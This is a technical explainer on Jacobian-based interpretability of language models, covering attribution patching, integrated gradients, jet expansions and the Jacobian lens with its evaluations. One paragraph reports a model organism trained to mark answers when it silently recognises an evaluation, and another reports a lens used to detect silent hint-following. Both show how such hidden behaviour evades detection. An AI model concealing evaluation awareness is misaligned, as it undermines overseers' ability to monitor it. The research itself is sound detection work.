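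*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) later found that, for relations between word forms, the average Jacobian worked nearly as well without b. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the Jacobian approximation to a larger set of relations.

### Gradient estimates of activation patching

Activation patching measures the importance of a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with the one from a different prompt and rerunning the model. This takes one forward pass per component. Attribution patching estimates the same effects by multiplying each replacement's change δ by the gradient of the score of interest, so a single backward pass covers every component. The estimate is a first-order approximation applied to a large δ.

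*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with actual effects for connections between components and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The gradient overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the largest outlier, the effect levelled off as the input moved towards the replacement, as a sigmoid does when its input moves away from 0.

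Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two reasons in *AtP* why the method misses important components. The first is saturated attention, which they address by recomputing the attention weights exactly after each change to a query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the sigmoid example, this would replace the predicted drop of 0.015 with the true drop of 0.50. The repair takes less than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

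Components can also go unnoticed because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, if a component raises a logit by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is only 0.01. Kramár and colleagues block gradients through one layer's contribution at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer breaks the cancellation, but the method needs a separate backward pass for each layer.

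In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, which they found to be 2 to 66 times that of the patched component's own activation function. They correct the estimate by adding ½δᵀHδ, which they compute by differentiating twice along δ without building H. For large changes, they divide the path into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

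| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

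The one-step correction doubled the error on Pythia because the change was too large for a second-order approximation. On factual recall, none of the methods came close to the measured effects.

The corrections also take a lot of compute. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per attention head for one step and ten for five steps, whereas activation patching gives the exact answer with one forward pass per head. Their score for flagging unreliable estimates uses the same second-derivative term as the correction, so it takes extra compute too. When a component's estimate looks unreliable, measuring its effect directly seems better in most cases.

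*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a small number of components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the remaining estimates. On GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

### Averaging the derivative along a path

Integrated gradients replace the derivative at the starting point with its average along the straight line to the end point. Applied to a Jacobian, this gives

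F(h + δ) − F(h) = J̄δ, where J̄ is the average of J(h + sδ) for s from 0 to 1.

The equation is exact for a smooth function, however strongly it curves. In practice, a program averages the Jacobian at a few points along the path. For the sigmoid's move from 6 to 0, the slopes at 5, 3 and 1 average 0.0828, and multiplying by 6 gives a drop of 0.497, which is almost exactly right. The slope at 3 alone gives 0.27, much closer than the 0.015 given by the slope at 6. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that estimates from gradients taken halfway along the path came close to the measured effect when the patched vector was at the position where the output was read.

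Each point on the path needs its own forward pass and backward or forward-mode passes, so a full matrix averaged over S points takes S·d derivative passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points per attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with eight billion parameters or more. The errors of around 40% on Gemma's factual recall are surprising, because with enough points the method should reproduce the true change. Either the slope changed very abruptly along the path, or the estimate and the measurement were for slightly different interventions.

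The averaged matrix also depends on the chosen end point. It is not the derivative at either end, and the straight line may pass through vectors that the model never produces. As with Golden's detached Jacobian, an exact equation for one vector does not determine the whole matrix. If the researcher only wants the total effect of one change, rerunning the model once is enough. Integrated gradients are more useful for dividing that effect among many inputs.

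### Higher-order terms and jet expansions

Adding more terms of the Taylor series still requires derivatives at only one point. When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to 0, the second-order term raises the predicted drop in output from 0.015 to 0.059, and the third-order term raises it to 0.15, still far from the actual drop of 0.50. For a width of 4,096, the complete second-order term has 69 billion entries for each source-target pair, or 275 GB in float32. Differentiating along one chosen direction avoids computing all these entries, but the result then applies only to that direction.

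Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, use Taylor polynomials differently, to rewrite a model as a sum of paths from input to output, plus a remainder. They call these rewrites jet expansions. (A k-jet is a function's Taylor polynomial up to order k.) When a nonlinear function receives a sum of contributions, they expand the function around each contribution separately and take a weighted average of the expansions. For example, suppose max(0, x) receives 3 + (−1) = 2. The first-order expansion around 3 gives 3 + (2 − 3) = 2, the correct output, and the one around −1 gives 0. Putting all the weight on the first expansion is exact, but equal weights give 1.

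The logit lens is the zeroth-order expansion of the decoder (the final normalisation and unembedding) around an intermediate vector. A first-order version adds the decoder's derivative multiplied by the difference between the final and intermediate vectors. For several GPT models, the average cosine similarity between the approximated and true logits was close to 1. This is weak evidence that the transformer blocks are nearly linear, because the calculation linearises only the decoder and uses the model's real final vector.

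Computation grows with the number of expansion points and the order. Expanding every block of a 32-block model would produce about 4.3 billion paths. Raising the order does not generally make the remainder vanish, because an expansion point can lie far from the function's actual input. The result also depends on the weights, which Chen and colleagues fitted with gradient descent in the lens experiments. They describe the expansions as algebraic rewrites intended to help interpretation rather than to minimise approximation error.

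## How and why are Jacobians averaged over a corpus?

Hernandez and colleagues averaged the Jacobians of eight prompts that shared one relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead averages Jacobians over a thousand unrelated texts to get one matrix per layer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find which words an intermediate vector makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

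### From the average matrix to a list of words

For layer ℓ, the corpus-averaged Jacobian is

J_ℓ = E[∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)],

where E is an average over texts, source positions t and target positions t′ from t onwards. To decode a vector h from layer ℓ, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Multiplying by J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers, and the researcher reads the words with the highest scores.

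J_ℓh is the average first-order change in later vectors when h is added to the residual stream. It is not an estimate of the final vector because the J-lens, unlike the linear map of Hernandez and colleagues, has no offset.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the residual stream, called that token's J-lens vector. A token's score is approximately the dot product of h with its J-lens vector, up to a scale factor set by the normalisation. Researchers can also add these vectors to the residual stream or remove them from it to test whether they affect the output.

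### Why one text is not enough

Anthropic's researchers average Jacobians over a corpus to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from its use of the concept in one text. As an invented example, suppose an intermediate vector represents France. Strengthening this vector raises the logit of "France" by 2 in each of three texts. It also raises the logit of another word by 5, but that word depends on the text: "Paris" in the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", "wine" in a text about vineyards, and "Macron" in a text about elections.

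The three Jacobians would decode the same vector as "Paris", "wine" and "Macron" respectively. Their average gives "France" a score of 2 and each of the other words about 1.7. With more texts, the scores of the words that depend on context fall further below that of "France".

Averaging only works if the model represents a concept by a similar direction in different texts. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, argues that this is efficient because many parts of a model need to read and write the same concept. The review also explains why the average includes later target positions. When a model processes "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it looks up facts about him before it has any information about which one will be relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan" but a plausible later one, so derivatives to later positions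 can capture it.

Jacobians can also be averaged within smaller groups instead of over the whole corpus. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the vectors at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. It then combines the eight averages with positive or negative weights.

### The estimator on the two-position example

The earlier example with two positions has the derivatives J(1←1) = 4, J(2←1) = 3 and J(2←2) = 2. Seeding both targets at once sums the derivatives for each source, which gives 7 for position 1 and 2 for position 2. Anthropic's code averages these sums over the sources in a text, which gives 4.5 here, and then averages the results over texts.

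The plain mean over the three pairs is 3. A text of T tokens has T sources but T(T+1)/2 pairs, so the code's result is (T+1)/2 times the plain mean, or 1.5 times in the example.

The normalisation in the readout removes this factor if all the texts have the same length. Otherwise, the code gives longer texts more weight.

We could also read the formula as averaging over each source's targets and then over sources, which gives (3.5 + 2)/2 = 2.75. This method gives more weight to sources near the end of a text, which have few targets, so with matrices the result is generally not a scalar multiple of either of the other two.

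The code's version measures the average effect of adding the same vector at every position. If we add the same small amount to both inputs, the first output changes at a rate of 4 and the second at a rate of 3 + 2 = 5, so the average is again 4.5. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* relies on this when it tests J-lens vectors by adding them at every position from 16 onwards.

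### Means, medians and outliers

Some positions and texts have much larger Jacobians than others, and these large Jacobians can dominate the mean. If an entry equals 1 in each of four texts and 96 in a fifth text, its mean is 20 but its median is 1. Anthropic's researchers therefore also tried taking the median of each matrix entry across texts.

An entry-by-entry median leaves out any effect that appears in fewer than half of the texts, even if the effect is real. Multiplying a vector by the median matrix also may not give the median effect, whereas multiplying it by the mean matrix always gives the mean effect. For example, if three texts have the one-row Jacobians (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the vector (1, 1) has effects of 1, 1 and 0, with a median of 1. But the median matrix is (0, 0), which gives an effect of 0.

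Another option is to remove outliers before averaging. Anthropic's researchers tried leaving out positions where the residual stream had an unusually large norm, and texts whose Jacobians were unusually large, using a cutoff of a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. Such a filter needs a reasonably large sample, because an outlier also raises the standard deviation. With ten texts, no value can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a cutoff of three would never remove anything.

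Neither these choices nor leaving out the first several tokens of each text made much difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out early tokens mattered much more in an independent test on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. In early layers, leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's typical rank for the correct next word from 8,320 to 408.

Large Jacobians may also be the most informative. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every source-target pair. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, especially in later layers. In many of these pairs, the source and target were the same position or neighbours. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones.

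Yan and colleagues found that averaging only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians significantly improved the lens's ability to find intermediate concepts. Anthropic's filters instead remove the largest values. The two approaches are compatible if a few extreme values are artefacts while other large values carry most of the signal. Yan and colleagues also tried to separate next-word predictions from broader concepts by keeping or removing the same-position Jacobians, but the two abilities improved and worsened together. They describe this work as in progress.

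### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which decodes an intermediate vector directly, is the J-lens with J_ℓ set to the identity. The tuned lens first applies a matrix and an offset, which are trained separately for each layer to make the decoded prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The J-lens computes its matrix from derivatives, without training.

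Anthropic's researchers compared the three on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next word. The sets covered multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. A lens succeeded at k if the concept was among its top k words at any layer. The researchers combined the success rates for different values of k into a score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

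The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations, but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest, and was near zero on associations and poetry. The next token in those two sets was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would tend to show that instead of the concept.

One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, without showing the intermediate step, "Mars".

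The ranking reverses when the goal is to predict the model's next word. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. Anthropic's researchers consider the J-lens's poor result an advantage, because they want to see intermediate steps rather than an early guess at the answer. How the lenses compare therefore depends heavily on the test.

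The J-lens's benefit over the logit lens also depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly. One of them, told to think of a sport without naming it, described a boot hitting a sphere. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word weakly everywhere, and the J-lens only made it stand out more.

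### How many texts the average needs

Anthropic's default is 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. When the researchers varied the number of texts from 1 to 1,000, the J-lens beat both other lenses with as few as 10, and adding more improved it modestly. According to the review, even a single text gives a fairly good lens. One text of 128 tokens contributes 8,256 source-target pairs, although these are far from independent.

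If the texts are independent samples, increasing their number from 10 to 1,000 reduces the random error in the average by a factor of ten. The lens improved only modestly, so most of its remaining failures probably have another cause. For example, the lens can only show single tokens, and some concepts have no single-token name. Finding the right word also requires less precision than comparing the singular values of two matrices, so ten texts may be enough for the lens but too few for that comparison.

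Small samples make the method practical for large models. The reviewer's team used 25 texts for Qwen 3.6 27B and four for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters. The run on the larger model took about an hour on eight high-end graphics cards. The team reports reasonable results for that model but did not check them thoroughly.

### Average derivatives and regression

Another way to build a linear map is to fit one by regression, using pairs of intermediate and final vectors. Yan and colleagues use a result known as Stein's lemma to show when this gives the same matrix as averaging Jacobians. For a smooth function f of an input h with a Gaussian distribution (and f not growing too fast),

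E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit. For example, let f(x) = x³, where x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average derivative is the mean of 3x², which is 3. The regression slope is the mean of x⁴ divided by the mean of x², which is also 3.

The equality can fail for other distributions. If x is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, the derivative is 3 at both points, but the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, the estimated errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian inputs were both larger when the source layer was further from the target. They suggest this explains why the J-lens gives poor results in early layers. To get a total error, they add the squared prediction error of the best linear fit to the squared difference between the two matrices. This sum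 equals the prediction error of the averaged Jacobian only if the coordinates of h are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.

The theorem also treats the output as a function of h alone, but in a transformer the output depends on the vectors at other positions too. Suppose the output is h + c, where c comes from another token and always equals h in the corpus. The Jacobian with respect to h is 1 because it holds c fixed, while regression gives a slope of 2 because c rises with h. The two methods can therefore give different results even when the function is linear and the inputs are Gaussian.

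This supports the review's explanation that the J-lens outperforms the tuned lens because regression picks up concepts that merely tend to occur together. The review also argues that an infinitesimal change allows no further nonlinear processing. Stein's lemma weakens that argument, because averaging infinitesimal effects over Gaussian inputs gives the same slope as regression, however nonlinear the function is.

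Anthropic's researchers ran into a similar problem when they extended the lens to multi-token words. Their "template lens" averages the vectors that occur just before a word and adjusts for the overall covariance, which would approximate the J-lens under Stein's lemma. They report that in some respects it behaves more like the tuned lens and shares some of that lens's faults.

### Changing the output with J-lens vectors

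Decoding a concept does not show that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Anthropic's researchers tested this by exchanging concepts. If the residual stream has a component of 5 along the J-lens vector for "Soccer" and 1 along the one for "Rugby", the swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves everything else alone. (The calculation also corrects for any overlap between the two vectors.)

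Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" when asked to think of a sport and then name it, and "Rugby" after the swap. Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item from outside the model's top ten answers into its top five in 88% of trials.

This result follows partly from the method, since a J-lens vector is defined as a direction that promotes its word on average. Multi-step questions are a harder test because the swap changes an intermediate concept and succeeds only if the model gives the answer implied by the new one. J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other two lenses in all three sizes of Claude tested. Removing the J-lens vector of the intermediate concept also changed the predicted distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence.

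The reviewer considers an alternative explanation, that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are simply similar, so changing one also changes the other. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. But the reviewer found the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers took vectors for whole concepts and split each into a part that 16 J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Results like these led the researchers to compare the J-lens directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of how the brain shares information among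 its parts.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent replication attempt, the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next word on 60 prompts. Averaging the Jacobians over 150 texts instead of 30 barely changed the result.

This does not contradict Anthropic's paper, which also ranks the J-lens last at predicting the next word. A second test is more troubling because it covered words further ahead, which the J-lens is supposed to capture. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave the words at the next five positions log-probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did. For comparison, a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary is only 10.8 nats below certainty. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the first of these words to 7.3 for the fifth.

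The replication did not look for unspoken intermediate concepts, on which Anthropic bases its case for the J-lens. Using GPT-2 also favoured the logit lens, which earlier research had found to work reasonably well on that model. Still, the results show that the J-lens should not be treated as a forecast of upcoming text, at least in small models.

Another test on GPT-2 medium suggests a cause. The strongest directions in the averaged Jacobian were about ten times as strong as the skip connection and had more to do with grammar and punctuation than with meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity to the averaged Jacobian improved next-word predictions at every layer. Some improvement is unsurprising, because a large enough multiple turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens, so the Jacobian contributed something useful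 there.

### Other independent tests

*The Jacobian lens*, an online chapter, repeats Anthropic's test for intermediate concepts with a separately computed lens. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, scoring 0.781 to the logit lens's 0.432 on typos. The review also reports that its team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. These results and the GPT-2 results suggest that the J-lens is better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts but not at predicting text.

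The reviewer attributes most of this advantage to later target positions, because versions restricted to the current position only slightly outperformed the logit lens. Anthropic's researchers describe the same results as fairly consistent across versions. The reviewer adds that Anthropic's scores may understate the benefit in earlier layers, because a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer.

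The reviewer expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of unexpected behaviour than for confirming them, and expects many false positives. One reply to the review described a test on Qwen2.5-7B that used the lens to detect whether a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin set in advance. But the lens did not produce the false positives that the reviewer had predicted.

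Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised that it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. To test whether the J-lens could predict the sign, they added up the probabilities it gave, before the sign appeared, to words about evaluation or deployment. None of the 22 scores they tried predicted the sign reliably.

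Anthropic's researchers had reported that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens when Claude was being evaluated. The two findings are compatible, since a word can appear in some evaluations without being a reliable sign of them. Donnelly and colleagues also computed the lens on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, which may have made it less accurate. But linear probes and a version of the model trained to answer questions about internal vectors were also unreliable, so the difficulty is not specific to the J-lens.

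## How does one token's Jacobian differ from the average?

A corpus-averaged Jacobian can behave unlike any of the individual Jacobians in the average. Suppose two texts have the diagonal Jacobians diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1). Each scales one coordinate ten times as much as the other. Their mean is diag(0.55, 0.55), which scales every direction equally.

### The singular values of a mean

Both matrices have singular values of 1 and 0.1, so averaging the singular values gives 1 and 0.1 again, but the mean matrix has two singular values of 0.55. By the entropy formula, the effective rank is 1.06 for each text but 2 for the mean. Someone who looked only at the mean would conclude that the model passes on both directions equally well, which is false for both texts.

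Averaging can also hide a direction completely. If the Jacobians from two texts are diag(1, 2) and diag(1, −2), the second direction has the larger effect in both, but with opposite signs. These effects cancel in the mean, diag(1, 0), and the effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1. This might happen with a direction that represents negation, if it raises the logit of "yes" after one question and lowers it after another.

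The largest singular value of a mean matrix can't exceed the average of the individual matrices' largest singular values, because the mean of several vectors is never longer than their average length. But smaller singular values can rise, as in the first example, where 0.1 became 0.55.

Ostrow and colleagues extend the first example to matrices of any size. They give each text's matrix the same singular values, e^(−β), e^(−2β), …, but assign them to directions at random in each text. As the number of texts grows, all the singular values of the mean matrix approach a single number. With 100 directions and β = 0.1, the largest singular value in each text is about 20,000 times the smallest, while those of the mean are all close to 0.095. Real transformers presumably do not assign singular values to directions at random, but the example proves that the spread of singular values in an averaged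 Jacobian does not determine the spread for individual tokens. To describe individual tokens, the researcher has to compute the singular values of each matrix and then average those.

### Magnitude and two kinds of coherence

Whether a direction survives the averaging depends on how consistent its effects are. Ostrow and colleagues split this consistency into two parts, one for target positions within a text and one for different texts. Let K_c(τ) be the Jacobian J(t+τ←t), where the context c is a text together with a source position t, and the lag τ is the number of tokens from source to target. Write G_c for the mean of K_c(τ) over lags from 1 to H, and J̄ for the mean of G_c over contexts. For a unit vector v, the three factors are

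- magnitude: a(v) = the mean of ‖K_c(τ)v‖ over contexts and lags
- lag coherence: ρ_τ(v) = the mean of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts, divided by a(v)
- context coherence: ρ_c(v) = ‖J̄v‖ divided by the mean of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts.

The magnitude is the average length of the response to a push along v, whatever direction the response takes. Lag coherence is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging over target positions within each context. It is 1 if the responses all point the same way. Context coherence is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. When we multiply the three factors, the denominators cancel:

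‖J̄v‖ = ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v).

The largest singular value of the averaged Jacobian is the maximum of this product over all unit vectors v. Each further singular vector maximises it among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

For example, suppose a push along v causes these changes in a later vector with two coordinates:

| Context | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Mean over lags | Length of the mean |
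|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 |
| B | (4, 0) | (0, −3) | (2, −1.5) | 2.5 |

The magnitude is the average length of the four responses, 3.5. The lag coherence is 2.5/3.5 ≈ 0.71. The mean over both contexts is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the context coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The product of the three factors is 2, the length of the averaged response.

Suppose a push along some direction always causes a response of length 10, but the responses in different contexts point in unrelated directions. Their average over n contexts has a length of about 10/√n, or 0.32 for 1,000 contexts. A direction that causes the same response of length 0.5 in every context would rank higher in the averaged Jacobian, although its effect in any one text is only a twentieth as large. The Jacobian lens would largely miss the stronger direction, because each word's J-lens vector is a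 combination of the averaged Jacobian's input singular vectors, weighted partly by the singular values. A direction with a small average response therefore contributes little to any word's vector.

The product formula holds for any collection of matrices, so no experiment could refute it, and it does not determine how large the factors are in a real model. The split between the two coherences also depends on the order of averaging. For example, the response might be 1 at lag 1 and −1 at lag 2 in one context, and the reverse in another. The cancellation is then attributed to the lags if we average over lags first, and to the contexts if we average over contexts first.

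The theory also leaves out lag 0, the same-position Jacobians, which Anthropic's default lens includes. These Jacobians contain an identity term that is the same in every text, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

### Which directions should survive

Ostrow and colleagues predict which directions have high coherence by assuming that each Jacobian is a sum of modes, each carrying one input direction to one output direction. In their model, some modes are the same in every context, and the rest are specific to one context. A shared mode's strength is e^(Tχ + τμ), where T is the number of remaining layers, χ is the mode's growth rate per layer and μ is its growth rate per token. The mode can also rotate by an angle θ per token.

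Averaging the Jacobian over lags favours modes that change slowly from token to token. A mode that rotates by 90° per token without shrinking averages to zero over four tokens, while one that neither rotates nor shrinks keeps its full strength. Averaging over contexts reduces the context-specific part of the Jacobian if that part's responses to the same perturbation overlap little between contexts. If the overlap is at most 1% and the context-specific part is on average no stronger than the shared part, averaging reduces it to at most 10% of the strength of the strongest shared mode.

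Ostrow and colleagues use the theory to explain some of Anthropic's findings. When Claude concentrated on a topic while copying an unrelated sentence, the J-lens showed words related to the topic. Ostrow and colleagues attribute this to high lag coherence, because the topic stays relevant at every position. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because lag coherence is a consistent response to a push at one position, which is different from a topic being present in the vectors at many positions.

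Anthropic's researchers found that a small set of J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of Claude's internal vectors. They explain this algebraically. None of the three factors depends on how much the vectors vary along v, so a direction can dominate the averaged Jacobian whether it accounts for almost none of the variance or almost all of it.

### Tests on a task with known answers

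Ostrow and colleagues built an artificial language to vary the factors separately. Three hidden variables each move around a ring of eight positions. At each step, a variable either continues its regular motion, with some random jitter, or jumps to a random position. The probability that it continues is called its persistence. About one token in five reveals all three positions and the others are blank, so a model must retain the last revealed positions and extrapolate from them to predict well.

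The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, whose Jacobian has a simple formula. The filter multiplies its stored estimate by a complex number α at each blank token and replaces the estimate at the next reveal. The size of α reflects how reliably the variable keeps to its motion, and its angle θ is the rotation per token. The response at lag τ is α^(τ+1) until the next reveal and zero afterwards. If ε is the probability of a reveal and r = |α|(1 − ε), summing over lags and averaging over contexts gives the singular value

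σ = |α| r / |1 − r e^(iθ)|.

(This omits a constant factor that is the same for every variable.)

We can use the formula to compare a moving variable with a still one. With the task's settings, a variable with a persistence of 0.95 that moves a quarter of the way around the ring per token has a magnitude of 1.50. Its singular value is only 0.44 because its responses at different lags partly cancel. A still variable with a persistence of about 0.65 has the same singular value, so the lens ranks the two equally, although the moving variable's typical effect is more than three times as large.

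The researchers then trained small transformers, with two layers and a width of 128, until the models predicted as well as the filter. They computed each model's averaged Jacobian and checked whether its leading singular vectors matched the directions that encode the three variables, in the order the theory predicted. Each test used eight training runs with slightly different settings.

| Factor varied | Values for the three variables | Order of the variables in the transformers |
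|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Persistence of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 | As predicted in all runs |
| Lag coherence | No motion, a quarter turn and a half turn per token | As predicted from the embeddings in all runs, and from between the layers in all but one |
| Context coherence | Coherence of 0, 0.75 and 1 | As predicted, but with more noise |

In the context test, each ring had two positions, and the token before a reveal marked the revealed position as real or reversed. If half the reveals are reversed, the same revealed position has opposite effects equally often, so the average response is zero.

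The transformers differed most clearly from the theory in this test. The variable for which the theory predicted a coherence of 0 had a much higher coherence, while the other two had lower coherence than predicted. Several singular vectors also matched other features of the task, such as whether the current token was a reveal. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a way that does not depend on context.

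They also trained 220 transformers to find the persistence at which a motionless variable overtakes a moving one. The formula was almost exactly right for the Bayes filter, but for the transformers it was off by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two layers.

Ostrow and colleagues predict only the order of the variables in a transformer, because its outputs are on a different scale from the filter's. Three variables have only six possible orders, so one correct prediction would be weak evidence, but repeated success over many training runs is unlikely to be chance. The tests show that the theory works in small networks whose task makes the three factors easy to separate. The researchers list this narrow scope as a limitation and did not measure the factors in a language model.

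### Lenses for effects that change from token to token

A plain average over lags suppresses rapidly changing effects, so Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of "ω-J-lenses" that multiply the Jacobian at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω to 0 gives the plain average, while setting it to π flips the sign of the Jacobian at every other lag. If the responses at four successive lags are 1, −1, 1 and −1, their plain average is 0, but the average after flipping every other sign has a size of 1.

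On the artificial language, each setting of ω gave the most weight to variables whose rotation matched it. The plotted results come from a single training run. The researchers expect high frequencies to bring out information that changes from word to word in a language model, such as syntax, but they have not tested this.

Computing such a lens would take about twice as many backward passes as computing the plain average. The usual procedure seeds every target position with the same one-hot vector. This computation would instead multiply the seed at position t′ by cos(ωt′) in one backward pass and by sin(ωt′) in another. The two passes give the real and imaginary parts of the weighted sum, up to a known rotation for each source.

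The weights ω depend only on the lag, so no choice of them can recover a direction whose effect reverses at random between contexts. One remedy is to average JᵀJ instead of J. For both diag(1, 2) and diag(1, −2), JᵀJ is diag(1, 4), so the average keeps the second direction, and the square root of its entry gives the response's size, 2. The averaged JᵀJ gives the typical size of each direction's effect but not which words the effect promotes.

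### 768 Jacobians from each of four language models

Ostrow and colleagues also compared individual Jacobians with their mean in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They took six texts from each of 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, three kinds of code, mathematics, news, poems, contracts and recipes, and cut each text to 57 tokens. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle block to the next token at the last block, then took the element-wise mean.

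To compare the singular values, the researchers took the logarithms of the largest 100 for each matrix. They then plotted each matrix as a point using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They fitted the axes to the individual matrices, then added the mean matrix to the plot. To compare the singular vectors, they measured the angles between the 100-dimensional spaces spanned by each matrix's leading vectors, and used the resulting distances to make a second set of plots.

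Both sets of plots are meant to show visually that the mean's singular values and singular vectors can differ greatly from those of individual Jacobians, but neither comes with a number for the difference. The singular-value plots include only the axes on which the individual matrices vary most, so they can't show the full distance between the mean and the individual matrices. From the second set, a reader can't tell whether the individual matrices share any leading directions without the actual distances, because two random 100-dimensional spaces inside a much larger one are already close to perpendicular.

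A simple summary would be the ratio of the mean matrix's squared size (the sum of its squared entries) to the average squared size of the individual matrices. The ratio is 1 if all the matrices are identical and about 1/768 ≈ 0.0013 if they are unrelated. It is 0.60 for the pair diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1), and 0.20 for the pair diag(1, 2) and diag(1, −2). The 768 matrices would also be enough to measure magnitude and context coherence for any direction at this lag, but lag coherence would require Jacobians for more target positions.

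The four-model comparison uses Jacobians to the next token, which probably makes the mean look less typical than it would in the Jacobian lens. Same-position Jacobians all share an identity term that next-token Jacobians lack, so the mean of same-position Jacobians should be closer to the individual matrices. The comparison therefore applies most directly to how a token affects the next position, and it doesn't measure how far a full J-lens matrix is from the matrices averaged to produce it.

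### The average as a regression slope

Yan and colleagues use Stein's lemma to interpret the average Jacobian differently. If the internal vectors have a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of a linear regression.

They derive this from an identity that does not require a Gaussian distribution. Let p(h) be the probability density of the internal vector h, and let s(h) be the gradient of log p(h), known as the score. If p is smooth and the output f(h) does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

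E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ].

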